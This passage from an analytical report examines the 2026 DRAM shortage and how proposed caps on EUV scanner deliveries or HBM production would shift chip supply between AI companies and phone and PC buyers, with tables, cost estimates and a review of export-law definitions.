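| March 2026 | Patel | about −27% |
| May 2026 | IDC | −13.9% |
| August 2026 | IDC | −16.7% |
| December 2026 | IDC | −14% |

Patel expected phone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026, and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. IDC's latest estimate for 2026 is 1.09 billion. Part of the gap is because Patel started well below IDC's figure of 1.27 billion for 2025, but he also expected a percentage fall nearly twice as large as IDC now estimates. His own firm's milder forecast was about right for both phones and PCs.

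IDC forecasts 953 million phones for 2027, far above Patel's range. Counterpoint is even more optimistic and expects a fall of only 6%, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026).

IDC's forecasting record was uneven. In December 2025 it expected an average phone price of $465 in 2026, and the figure is now $586. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) predicted a larger fall in shipments than IDC does now. The improvement in the forecast is odd after a record fall in the third quarter. Stockpiling by phone makers may explain some of it, since IDC counts phones when makers ship them. Early in the fourth quarter, retail sales were down 22% in China during its Singles' Day shopping festival and 30% in India.

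IDC made its December 2025 forecast after DRAM prices had started to surge, and it still missed nearly all of the fall in phone shipments. Forecasting how an EUV cap would affect phones would also require predicting the size of the chip shortage, so the error could easily be larger.

### Why cheap phones suffered most

Patel uses the iPhone as his example of an expensive phone, and believes it has 12 gigabytes of DRAM. At the old price of $3 to $4 a gigabyte, that memory cost Apple $36 to $48. At $12 a gigabyte, his figure for March 2026, it cost $144, or about $100 more. More expensive flash memory brought the total increase to roughly $150.

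A cheap phone has less memory, so its cost rises by less in dollars but by more as a share of its price. The second row below is a hypothetical phone whose maker pays the same prices for DRAM as Apple:

| Phone | DRAM cost at $3–4 a gigabyte | DRAM cost at $12 a gigabyte | Increase | Increase as a share of the phone's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000, with 12 gigabytes | $36–48 | $144 | $96–108 | about 10% |
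| $150, with 4 gigabytes | $12–16 | $48 | $32–36 | 21–24% |

Memory prices kept rising after March. If IDC's figure of 4.5 times applies to the DRAM in phones, 12 gigabytes cost about $160 to $215 by the third quarter.

Patel expected buyers to pay about $250 more for an iPhone, but Apple raised the price of its Pro models by only $100. Apple may have absorbed some of the cost or still had memory on cheaper contracts. Makers of cheap phones are less able to do either, because they make little profit on each phone and, according to Patel, have generally not signed long agreements for memory. Higher memory prices therefore affect them sooner, and they must either pass the increase on to customers with little money to spare or stop making the phone.

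The same divide appeared in the third quarter. Apple's shipments fell 4.0% and Samsung's 5.8%, while those of Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo, Chinese makers that sell many cheap phones, fell between 29% and 35%. Counterpoint says Samsung did well partly because supplies of components for mid-range phones were stable.

Xiaomi chose to sell fewer, more expensive phones. Its shipments fell 29.1%, but its average price rose 39.8% to about $222, according to 72news.ru's *Спрос ИИ на память обвалил мировой прогноз поставок смартфонов* (2026). These figures imply that its phone revenue fell by only about 1%. Judging by revenue alone, Xiaomi lost less than the people who would have bought its cheapest models.

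IDC expects makers to ship only about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). It expects a smaller fall for the whole market, because shipments of phones above $200 would rise slightly, from about 737 million to 773 million. Some of these will be phones that used to cost less than $200, so fewer people will have to go without a new phone than the fall in cheap phones suggests.

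People in poorer countries are likely to lose the most. According to Bez Kabli, a small news site, IDC forecasts that the phone market will fall in 2027 by 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa and by 3% in the United States. IDC attributes the smaller American fall to the larger share of expensive phones there and to phone companies that let customers pay in instalments.

Memory costs are also pushing affordable PCs out of the market, according to *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026). IDC warned in December that the holiday season might be the last chance to get a mainstream laptop at a budget price. Some with 16 gigabytes of memory were then selling for less than $500.

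### How much AI gains when consumers buy less

When people buy fewer phones and PCs, memory makers can sell the unused DRAM to AI companies or make HBM on the same wafer capacity. Chiam and colleagues calculated how much DRAM this would free in 2026. The last column below converts their results into HBM, which takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit:

| Fall in consumer shipments | DRAM freed, in billions of gigabits | Share of all DRAM demand | Extra HBM those wafers could make, as a share of HBM demand |
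|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 | about 3% | 8–11% |
| 25% | 27.7 | about 7% | 20–27% |
| 50% | 55.4 | about 14% | 40–53% |

On this scale, IDC's estimated 14% fall in phones and PCs would free memory equal to about 4% of DRAM demand. The true figure is probably lower. The scenarios assume that the memory freed is proportional to the number of devices lost, but most of the phones lost in 2026 were cheap ones with less memory than average.

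Even a large loss of consumer sales therefore does little to relieve an AI-driven shortage. Chiam and colleagues thought in March that a 10% fall would free too little memory to change the market much, and that memory makers had already planned for a fall of 10 to 15%. Over the rest of the year, shipments fell by about that much and DRAM prices still rose, which supports their view. Memory makers also kept moving capacity to servers, so the supply of phone DRAM stayed tight even as phone production shrank.

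The result is similar for processors. Chiam and colleagues expected smartphones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Moving 5% of those, about 22,000 wafers, to AI would produce about 100,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips or 300,000 more of Google's TPU v7. Moving 25% would produce about 700,000 more Rubins. That is enough processors for about 2 gigawatts of data centres, or roughly a tenth of estimated AI chip production in 2026.

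Those 2 gigawatts would also need about 340,000 DRAM wafers. AI companies could not use all the processor capacity that phone makers gave up unless they also got that memory.

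## Who would lose chips under a cap with no exemptions?

Buyers of phones, PCs and ordinary memory would probably lose chips before AI companies did, because AI companies have been willing to pay more to keep growing. How much those buyers lose depends at least as much on how fast AI demand grows as on how strict the cap is. A simple model illustrates this, though its results are not forecasts. If AI demand grew by 40% a year, other chips would still have somewhat more EUV capacity in 2029 than in 2026, even with deliveries frozen at 48 scanners a year. If AI demand doubled every year, other chips would lose a third of their capacity by 2028 even without a cap.

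### Three delivery plans and two rates of AI growth

The model starts in 2026 with 300 scanners, the top of Patel's range. Each scanner makes about 590,000 passes a year. AI chips initially use a quarter of the passes, the equivalent of 75 scanners, and all other chips share the remaining 225. In the model, a new scanner starts work the year after ASML ships it, and no scanner is taken out of service.

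The cap starts in January 2027 and overrides existing orders, so it first reduces output in 2028. If ASML delivers as planned, the number of working scanners rises from 365 in 2027 to 560 in 2029. It rises to 461 if deliveries stay at 48 a year, and remains at 365 if they stop.

AI demand follows one of two paths. It either doubles every year or grows by 40% a year, which is within the range of 25 to 50% implied by the estimates of AI chip production for 2026 and 2027. The table shows how many scanners are left for other chips if AI buyers get every pass they want:

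| AI demand | Year | Scanners AI needs | Left with planned deliveries | Left with 48 a year | Left with no deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2026 | 75 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| Doubles yearly | 2027 | 150 | 215 | 215 | 215 |
| | 2028 | 300 | 150 | 113 | 65 |
| | 2029 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grows 40% a year | 2027 | 105 | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| | 2028 | 147 | 303 | 266 | 218 |
| | 2029 | 206 | 354 | 255 | 159 |

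The assumption is wrong where it produces zeros, since some phone and PC buyers would outbid AI companies long before chips for those devices ran out. But the AI demand behind the zeros is conceivable. Patel says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants 52 gigawatts of new capacity a year by the end of the decade, and that Anthropic probably needs the same. The companies may not order that much, but at 3.5 scanners a gigawatt, the two alone would need about 360 scanners, nearly all the world would have if deliveries stopped.

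On the slower path, other chips lose 28% of the passes they would otherwise have had in 2029 if deliveries freeze, and 55% if deliveries stop. AI chips lose none in either case. If both groups lost the same proportion instead, each would lose 18% under the freeze and 35% under the stop.

In the model, other chips would have at least 225 scanners in 2029 as long as AI growth is no more than about 65% a year with planned deliveries, 47% with the freeze and 23% with the stop. However, 225 scanners may not make the same number of devices in 2029 as in 2026. Memory makers are adding EUV layers, so each wafer needs more passes, though newer generations fit more memory on a wafer.

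The number of scanners left for other chips depends heavily on AI's starting share. If AI already uses a third of all passes, other chips start with 200 scanners. With AI growing by 40% a year, they have about 187 in 2029 under the freeze and 91 under the stop. If AI starts at only 15% and grows at the same rate, other chips start with 255 scanners and have about 338 in 2029 under the freeze and 242 under the stop.

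Upgrades to installed scanners would reduce the loss. Jacob (2026), in *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*, reports that ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines rose 19% in the third quarter of 2026. If upgrades made every scanner a hypothetical 5% faster each year, the capacity for other chips in 2029 would equal 217 scanners even with no deliveries, close to the starting number. A use cap that cut passes by a fifth in 2028 would leave the equivalent of about 360 of the planned 450 scanners. That is nearly the same as stopping deliveries a year earlier, but upgrades would not add capacity under a use cap.

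### What a scarce pass is worth

If chipmakers sell to the highest bidder, a loose cap can shrink the supply of non-AI chips without slowing AI, because each scarce EUV pass goes to whoever will pay most for one more. In 2028, the freeze removes 37 scanners from the planned total. AI companies can keep their supply intact by raising their offers until other buyers give up 37 scanners' worth of chips. AI chip production starts to fall only when the remaining buyers value a pass more than AI companies do.

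AI companies could offer high prices for EUV passes. Suppose they would pay $5 billion more for a gigawatt of chips than they do now. A gigawatt needs about 2 million passes, so they would pay up to $2,500 extra per pass. For comparison, a $350 million scanner used for five years costs about $120 per pass.

The $5 billion is a fairly cautious assumption. Patel puts the full cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion, so the $5 billion would add 10%. AI companies rent a gigawatt of computing for $10 to $13 billion a year, so the extra cost equals five or six months' rent. Some AI companies have signed two- to three-year contracts at $2.40 an hour for Nvidia's older H100 chips, which cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run.

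Large buyers have already absorbed increases of this size. According to *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026), Microsoft's planned capital spending of $190 billion for fiscal 2026 includes about $25 billion for higher component prices. Meta raised its spending range by $10 billion for the same reason.

The effect on a phone depends on how many EUV passes its chips use. The estimate here assumes the sizes of the phone's processor and memory dies. If the processor is 100 square millimetres, an N3 wafer has room for about 640 of them, and about 540 work if the yield is 85%. If the wafer needs 16 to 20 EUV passes, depending on the version of N3, each working processor uses 0.03 to 0.037 of a pass.

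Memory adds less to a phone's EUV use. A DRAM wafer produces about 1,300 working dies if each die is 45 square millimetres and the yield is 90%. Each die stores 16 gigabits, so a phone with 12 gigabytes of memory needs six. If each wafer takes five EUV passes, those six dies use about 0.023 of a pass, which brings the phone's total to between 0.05 and 0.06.

The laptop below has a processor like Apple's basic Mac processors. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong et al., 2026) lists these at 150 to 170 square millimetres and gives an N3 yield above 80% for a die at the lower end of that range. The cheap phone has a processor made without EUV.

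| Device | EUV passes for the processor | EUV passes for DRAM | Extra cost at $2,500 a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship phone, 12 gigabytes | 0.03–0.037 | 0.023 | $125–150 |
| Cheap phone, 4 gigabytes | 0 | 0.008 | about $19 |
| Laptop, 16 gigabytes | 0.06–0.07 | 0.03 | $225–250 |

The increase is 13 to 15% of the price of a $1,000 flagship phone, 13% of the price of a $150 phone, and about a quarter of the price of a $1,000 laptop. Cheap phones do better relative to flagships under the cap than in the memory shortage of 2026, because scarce EUV passes also make flagship processors more expensive.

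This calculation may understate the effect on cheap phones. Buyers will pay the same for a gigabyte of DRAM whether or not its maker used EUV, so a shortage of EUV-printed memory would raise the price of all comparable memory. A maker that uses EUV for only a few layers would earn a larger profit rather than save phone buyers money. The calculation also leaves out the phone's other chips and any markup that phone makers and shops add to their higher costs.

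The sum may instead be too high, for two reasons. The $2,500 is the most that AI companies would pay in this example, and the market price would be lower if other buyers gave up enough passes at, say, $1,000. TSMC may also choose to charge less than the market price. An extra $2,500 a pass would add $50,000 to an N3 wafer that now costs about $20,000, and Patel said in March that TSMC was not raising prices even though memory makers were. If TSMC held prices down, phone makers would face a shortage of wafers more than a higher price.

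### Who would give up their passes

AI companies would not outbid every phone maker. A gigawatt of AI capacity costs $50 billion and uses 2 million EUV passes, which is $25,000 per pass. A $1,000 phone uses 0.055 passes, so it brings in about $18,000 per pass, which is not much less. If the phone's maker could raise its price by 10%, it could pay about $1,800 more per pass. A $1,000 laptop uses more passes, so the same price increase would let its maker pay only about $1,050 more per pass.

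Which products lose chips depends on how customers react to higher prices. If they react as they did in 2026, expensive phones will keep most of their chips and cheaper devices will lose more.

Cheap phones use very little EUV, at 0.008 passes each. IDC expects the market to lose 353 million phones under $200 between 2025 and 2027, which would free fewer than 3 million passes, enough for about 1.4 gigawatts of AI chips. The 37 scanners that the freeze removes in 2028 could have made about 22 million passes. To free that many, the world would have to give up about 230 million laptops, 400 million flagship phones or 2.7 billion cheap phones, which is more cheap phones than it buys. Higher memory prices could therefore drive many poorer buyers out of the market while freeing little EUV capacity, and most of the passes would still have to come from other products.

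The model allocates about 133 million EUV passes to chips that are not for AI. Even if all 1.09 billion phones shipped in 2026 were flagships, they and the year's 255 million PCs would use only about 84 million of those passes. Unless some scanners stand idle, the rest must go to ordinary servers, graphics cards, consoles and the development of new processes. Those users would share the loss, and cloud companies that need ordinary servers can probably pay more than most households.

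### When AI companies could not take the passes

In the model, every pass is available to the highest bidder, but buyers contract for many chips long in advance. Kundojjala and colleagues put Apple's manufacturing purchase obligations at $56.2 billion in 2025 and say that TSMC knew Apple's orders three years ahead. Nvidia had about $90 billion of long-term contracts, according to Patel, and was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers.

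These contracts protect whoever signed early, whether or not they make AI chips. Patel says Google asked TSMC for more wafers after Google's AI business grew rapidly in 2025, but TSMC was sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10% more for 2026. Such contracts are becoming more common, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Makers of cheap phones would have the least protection because they generally lack long-term contracts for memory.

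TSMC may also favour some customers for reasons other than price. Patel says TSMC would rather give wafers to Amazon's Graviton, a general-purpose server processor, than to Amazon's AI chip, Trainium, because it expects steadier demand for Graviton. It treats AMD's processors the same way. Phones seem to get less protection. Chiam and colleagues write that AI customers are getting clear priority over consumer electronics at N3 in 2026, partly because their larger dies and more complex packaging bring in more money. Apple is better placed than most phone makers because it has paid for much of TSMC's growth. Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple to take 67% of the wafers on A14, a future TSMC node designed for both phones and data centres.

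An accelerator needs packaging and HBM as well as a processor, and figures from Epoch AI suggest that those two were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. Extra EUV passes for processors would have helped AI companies little that year, because they could not have packaged the extra dies or supplied them with memory. Using phone packaging lines would not have helped much, since Apple's phone chips and Nvidia's accelerators are packaged on different lines.

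Packaging has since become less of a problem, but HBM remains scarce. Nvidia wants HBM4, the next generation of this memory, to run at about 11 gigabits a second on each pin, and memory makers are struggling to reach that speed with acceptable yields. According to Patel, chipmakers also cannot quickly turn a logic fab into a DRAM fab, so scanners that print phone processors cannot easily print HBM instead. A delivery cap avoids this problem for AI companies because new scanners can still go to either logic or DRAM fabs, depending on which chipmakers bid more.

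Limits on power and finance could also slow AI's growth. Janardan Menon, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told Khaleej Times that difficulty financing and powering data centres could reduce demand for ASML's machines, but Patel expects power to stop being a major bottleneck within a couple of years. If these limits kept AI growth below 47% a year, other chips would have at least as much EUV capacity in 2029 as in 2026, even with deliveries frozen at 48.

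### What other chipmakers could do instead

Making the processor with an older process would save the most EUV in a flagship phone. Chipmakers can make 7-nanometre processors entirely with DUV, and doing so would free 0.03 to 0.037 EUV passes per phone, worth $75 to $90 at $2,500 a pass. The phone would be slower or have shorter battery life, and designers would need time to adapt their chips.

Using older processes would hurt phones less than AI systems. Patel explains that large AI models run on many chips at once, and that data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. Older processes fit less computing power on each chip, so an AI system needs more of these slow connections. A phone runs on one main processor, so it avoids this slowdown. But Patel thinks AI companies might use 7-nanometre chips if they became desperate enough for computing power, and phone makers would then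 have to compete for those wafers too.

China's experience shows that making advanced chips with DUV is possible but expensive. The consultancy Capstone's *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* describes DUV multi-patterning as uneconomic for most chipmakers because it raises costs and lowers yields, which Chinese fabs can bear with state support. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) puts the output of Huawei, the main designer of AI chips made this way, at a fraction of the US-led industry's. Export controls on other equipment also hold Huawei back, so its low output is not due to DUV alone.

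Moving chips to another advanced manufacturer would not reduce EUV use, because Intel and Samsung use it as well. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Intel's 18A-P process could yield a little over 70% for Apple's basic Mac processors, compared with over 80% at TSMC, so making the same number of working chips at Intel could take more wafers and more EUV. They also estimate that leaving TSMC would cost $2 to $5 billion for redesigning and retesting chips. Some makers are moving phone chips from N3 to TSMC's newer N2, which relieves the shortage of N3 wafers but still uses EUV.

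DRAM makers have the more practical option of printing more layers with DUV, as Micron reportedly does. Cutting five EUV layers to one would save four EUV passes per wafer. At $2,500 a pass, that is worth $10,000 a wafer, or about $45 for a phone with 12 gigabytes of DRAM. Multi-patterning that is unprofitable today could be profitable at that price, though none of these sources gives its extra cost per DRAM wafer.

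The necessary DUV machines may be available. In its July results, ASML (2026) planned to raise its capacity for immersion scanners, its most advanced DUV type, by 30%, from about 130 in 2026 to about 170. It was considering another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 220. But fabs would also need cleanroom space for the extra machines and time to change their processes. AI companies could use the same memory, which would let them make more chips with the passes they have. DRAM makers hope eventually to stack memory cells vertically and store far more data per EUV pass, but Patel does not expect this until the end of the decade or later.

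Device makers can also use less memory. Cutting a flagship phone's memory from 12 to 8 gigabytes saves only 0.008 passes, worth $19 in this model, but it would also have saved about $48 at the memory prices of March 2026. The phone would keep fewer apps ready to use. Cutting a laptop's memory from 16 to 8 gigabytes saves twice as much and would be more noticeable.

Chiam and colleagues expect companies that cannot get enough N3 wafers to sell existing products for longer. This saves the cost of a new design and can delay a move to a process with more EUV layers, but each device sold still needs as many EUV passes as before. People would save more EUV capacity by keeping their phones for longer. If everyone replaced their phone every four years instead of every three, annual sales would fall by a quarter, though many people would wait only because they could not afford a new one.

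### If the cap also stopped AI growth

Supporters of a cap could reply that consumers are short of chips because AI is growing so fast, so a cap that stopped this growth would help them. If AI stayed at its 2026 level of 75 scanners, other chips would indeed be better supplied than they are now. Their share would rise from 225 scanners in 2026 to 290 in 2029 if deliveries had stopped, 386 if deliveries had stayed at 48 a year, and 485 with planned deliveries.

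Stopping both EUV scanner deliveries and AI growth would leave other chips with more scanners in 2029 than having no policy only if AI would otherwise have grown by more than about 53% a year. If AI grew by 40% a year and deliveries went ahead as planned, other chips would have 354 scanners, compared with 290 if both stopped. Any benefit to other chips comes entirely from limiting AI, because once AI cannot expand, each scanner the cap keeps off the market could have made other chips.

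A cap on deliveries alone would be unlikely to stop AI growth. Even with no new scanners after 2026, AI companies could keep growing by taking passes from other chip buyers. At 40% growth a year, they would not need more capacity than all 365 scanners provide until 2031. AI growth would slow sooner if phone and PC buyers were willing to pay more, but their chips would then cost more.

A use cap could be strict enough to affect AI immediately, but it would face the same problem if anyone could buy the remaining passes. If AI companies will pay up to $2,500 extra for a pass, they won't cut back until the price increase exceeds that amount. By then, a flagship phone would cost at least $125 more to make.

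Directly limiting AI demand avoids this, because AI companies then have no reason to bid for the extra passes. It would also help memory supply more than the EUV figures suggest. HBM takes up so much wafer area per bit that memory makers that no longer needed to expand it could supply far more memory for phones and PCs from the same number of wafers.

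## Can a cap separate HBM from ordinary memory?

Finished HBM is easy to tell apart from ordinary DRAM, so a regulator could limit one without limiting the other. The two are much harder to tell apart while a wafer is in an EUV scanner, because only the mask differs. A limit on HBM would therefore work better if it applied to finished products rather than EUV passes. It could free a lot of memory for phones and PCs, since nearly all HBM goes to AI and each gigabit takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabit of ordinary DRAM. However, the limit would not cover the large amount of ordinary DRAM that AI servers also use.

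### How one fab makes both kinds

HBM and ordinary DRAM store data in the same kind of cell, and memory makers print both with the same scanners. SK hynix plans to buy about $8 billion of EUV equipment by the end of 2027 (Garg, 2026, *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply*). That would buy about 23 scanners at $350 million each, and any of them could print either product.

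The dies have different designs, though, and so need different masks. An HBM die has far more data connections than an ordinary one, and it needs room for through-silicon vias (TSVs), metal-filled holes that carry power and data from one die to the next. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes how a fab makes these. The fab etches deep holes in the wafer and fills them with metal, then attaches the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds and etches the back to expose the ends of the TSVs. Finally, it adds solder bumps to both sides to connect each die to those above and below it. The top die of a stack needs no TSVs and has bumps on only one side.

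The maker then stacks 8 or 12 of these dies on a base die, a logic chip that links the stack to the processor. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a Micron stack with twelve 24-gigabit dies, 36 gigabytes in all. A packaging company places the stack beside the processor. Ordinary DRAM dies usually go into their own small packages, which device makers solder onto a circuit board.

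| Step | Ordinary DRAM | HBM | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing the cells, including EUV passes | shared process | shared process, different masks | the mask in the scanner, or the fab's records |
| Making TSVs | usually none | in every die but the top one | the etching and filling machines, and the wafers |
| Adding bumps | on one side at most | on both sides, except for the top die | the wafers |
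| Stacking | usually one die or a few in a package | 8 or 12 dies on a base die | the finished stack |
| Testing | as chips and modules | as dies, then as a stack | test equipment and records |

Through-silicon vias (TSVs) are good evidence of HBM but not proof, because some high-capacity server modules also use DRAM dies joined by TSVs. The base die, with its thousand or more data connections, is a clearer sign. Neither sign would help an inspector at the scanner, because the fab finishes most of the EUV layers before it etches any TSVs. The inspector would have to rely on the mask.

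Some HBM needs no EUV for its memory dies. Micron makes its HBM4 from 1-beta DRAM and expects to move to 1-gamma with HBM4E in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026). Micron first used EUV at 1-gamma, so its HBM4 dies are made without EUV, while its newest ordinary DRAM uses it. SK hynix has announced that its HBM4 uses 1b dies, which have four EUV layers by press counts, and Samsung has announced that its HBM4 uses 1c dies, which have more than five. A ration of EUV passes for HBM would give Micron an advantage over SK hynix and Samsung, and would encourage them to print their HBM with DUV too.

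### Why HBM takes so much wafer area

Micron said at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, that HBM3E takes about three times as much silicon as DDR5 for the same capacity, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Part of the reason is that HBM dies store less per square millimetre. Patel and colleagues give 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre for an SK hynix DDR4 die and 0.16 for the company's HBM3, so HBM3 needs 1.85 times the area of DDR4 for the same capacity, even if every die works. TSVs account for much of the difference.

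Lower yields would account for most of the rest. HBM dies are harder to make because their TSVs have to deliver enough power to the top of the stack. Stacking adds further losses, since one failed bond can waste all the good dies in a stack. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of 8-layer stacks and 89% of 12-layer stacks survive. If 90% of ordinary dies work, the ratio would reach three only if about 55% of HBM dies ended up in a working stack (our calculation).

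Losses on that scale are believable, but they can shrink quickly. Samsung's HBM4 yield rose from around 60% to nearly 80% in six months, according to a Korean report relayed by TrendForce. If those figures cover the whole process, Samsung now gets about a third more HBM from each wafer. Each such improvement would allow more HBM to be made under a limit on HBM wafers, but not under a limit on finished HBM.

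But newer designs raise the ratio. HBM4 has twice as many data connections as HBM3E, which makes the die larger, according to TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity* (2025). Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4 and rise further with HBM4E. Micron executive Sumit Sadana expects it to reach nearly four only by HBM4E, though his estimate may reflect Micron's own products.

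### How much ordinary memory a limit would release

Chiam and colleagues' figures for consumer memory imply total DRAM demand of about 396 billion gigabits in 2026, of which HBM is about 35 billion. The table shows what would happen if memory makers cut HBM and used all the freed wafers for ordinary DRAM, gaining three to four gigabits for each gigabit of HBM cut. The last column assumes 12 gigabytes per phone.

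| Cut in HBM | Ordinary DRAM gained, in billions of gigabits | Increase in ordinary DRAM | Flagship phones this could equip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10–14 | 3–4% | 110–145 million |
| 25% | 26–35 | 7–10% | 270–365 million |
| 50% | 52–70 | 15–19% | 550–730 million |
| 100% | 105–140 | 29–39% | 1.1–1.5 billion |

Cutting HBM by a tenth would therefore release about as much memory as a 10% fall in sales of all consumer devices. This assumes HBM is 9% of DRAM bits. *Five Fun HBM Facts*, from the newsletter mkwsemiconductors, estimates 11%, which would make the gains about a fifth larger. The change would require no extra scanners if the freed wafers stayed on the same process, because they would need roughly as many EUV passes as before.

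Samsung reportedly runs about 150,000 DRAM wafers a month for HBM. If it moved a tenth of them to ordinary DRAM, it would make nearly 4 billion more gigabits of it a year, assuming the same die size and yield as earlier for phone memory. That is enough for about 39 million flagship phones.

Fabs can switch from HBM to ordinary DRAM more easily than the other way round. To make more HBM, a fab must add TSV machines, which Patel and colleagues call the main bottleneck. A fab switching to ordinary DRAM can skip the TSV steps, although this leaves expensive machines idle.

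A full conversion would still take time. Phones and PCs cannot use dies already made for HBM because the data connections are different, so makers would have to start with new wafers and masks. They would also need enough capacity to package and test the extra ordinary chips. If their HBM lines use an older process than the one buyers want, they may also have to replace some equipment. Patel says even moving a DRAM fab from one generation to the next takes a lot of retooling. HBM buyers with contracts would want their orders filled or their money back.

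The extra memory would not necessarily reach phones either. Cloud companies were already outbidding phone makers for ordinary DRAM in 2026, and an HBM limit would not stop them.

### Why accelerators need HBM

If AI companies got around a limit on HBM by using ordinary DRAM, the most obvious workaround, they would lose most of their memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. Patel compares the two types of memory along 11 to 13 millimetres of chip edge. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections in that space, each carrying about 10 gigabits a second, for a total of about 2.5 terabytes a second. DDR5 would have 64 or 128 connections and move 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less.

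Designers cannot simply add more connections, because data enters and leaves a chip at its edges. The scanner's field limits the size of a die, and AI chips typically use two sides for HBM and the other two for links to other chips.

Bandwidth matters because a language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's weights and stored data about the conversation so far from memory. An accelerator with eight 36-gigabyte HBM4 stacks could read all 288 gigabytes in about 14 milliseconds, or 70 times a second. With DDR5 along the same edges, the same read would take 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, which allows two to four reads a second (arithmetic). One read can serve many users at once, but each gets only one token from it.

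Ordinary DRAM would give AI companies three to four times as many gigabits per wafer, but Patel argues that the processors would be idle most of the time, waiting for data. He also doubts that customers would accept slower AI. He estimates that Anthropic could already sell a mode at half the speed for a quarter or a fifth of the price, and says it does not because nobody wants a slow model. That may be less true if HBM became scarce, because some work can run overnight and a large enough price difference would probably move it to slower chips.

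### What an HBM limit would miss

The largest gap is the ordinary DRAM inside AI servers. Each Vera, the host processor in Nvidia's Rubin systems, has 1,536 gigabytes of it. Micron sells memory modules of up to 256 gigabytes, so one Vera needs at least six (Micron, 2026).

Nvidia's main Rubin rack has 72 accelerators and 36 Vera host processors, or two accelerators per host. Each accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so each pair has 576 gigabytes, and the system contains 2.7 times as much ordinary DRAM as HBM. After adjusting for HBM's greater wafer area per gigabyte, the ordinary DRAM still takes 40 to 47% of the system's DRAM wafers, and a limit on HBM would not count any of it.

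That share may be too high for AI systems in general. At this rate, a gigawatt of Rubins would need 220,000 to 260,000 DRAM wafers, well above Patel's 170,000. He may assume less ordinary memory in each system, or denser chips. An HBM limit would also indirectly reduce some of the demand for ordinary memory, since fewer accelerators need fewer host processors. But Chiam and colleagues expect AI work such as preparing data and training models by trial and error to need more host processors for each accelerator over time, so some of the memory released by an HBM limit would go back to AI.

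Chip designers could also put less HBM in each accelerator, so that the amount allowed would equip more of them. If Nvidia built Rubin with 8-layer stacks instead of 12-layer ones, each Rubin would have 192 gigabytes, as much as the original Blackwell, and the same number of gigabits would equip 50% more accelerators. Each accelerator's bandwidth need not fall, because it would have the same number of stacks. A limit on the number of stacks would prevent this but would encourage taller stacks. Limiting total bandwidth might come closer to what AI chips need.

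Other AI chips use no HBM. In September 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, with 128 gigabytes of GDDR7 graphics memory. It was meant for reading long prompts, which takes a lot of calculation but less bandwidth than writing the answer. A month later Qualcomm announced the AI200, an inference card with 768 gigabytes of LPDDR, the kind of memory found in phones. Groq and Cerebras have built chips that keep the model in SRAM, a very fast memory on the processor itself. SRAM stores little data per square millimetre, so this approach moves demand from DRAM wafers to logic wafers.

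It is unclear how many of these chips the industry will buy, but a tight HBM limit would make all of them more attractive. If regulators extended the limit to graphics memory, it would also affect gaming cards and consoles. Extending it to LPDDR would affect phones, which the HBM limit was supposed to spare.

A worldwide limit would also have to include China. Patel and colleagues reported in August 2025 that the Chinese memory maker CXMT was expanding its HBM capacity, and expected its TSV capacity to match Micron's by the end of that year. CXMT cannot buy EUV scanners, so an EUV cap would not restrict its HBM.

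### The line in US export law

The United States already has a legal definition of HBM. In December 2024 it restricted exports of HBM to China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo (Federal Register, 2024). The definition uses "memory bandwidth density", which is the memory's bandwidth divided by the area of its package or stack. Memory with a density above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre counts as HBM.

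Current products are well above or well below that line. Micron's figures for an accelerator with eight HBM4 stacks imply about 115 square millimetres per die, so a stack moving 2.5 terabytes a second has a density of over 20 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Four DDR5 dies of 45 square millimetres each, which together move 64 gigabytes a second, reach less than 0.4. A maker could design memory to stay just under 2, but a chip with the footprint of an HBM4 stack would then move only about 230 gigabytes a second, less than a tenth of what HBM4 does.

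The definition excludes HBM that shares a package with a processor, because other export limits apply to the finished AI chip. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that Chinese buyers were using this exemption to get banned HBM in packages from which they could unsolder the stacks. A worldwide production limit could avoid the problem by counting each stack at the memory maker, before anyone packages it.

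US export rules also offer a small-scale model for counting HBM stacks. *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out when companies may send slower HBM (below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre) to packaging sites in restricted countries without a licence. For some of these sites, the exporter must get the finished packages back and check that they contain the number of stacks it sent. If the counts differ by more than 1%, it must explain the difference before shipping any more to that customer, and report to BIS if it cannot.

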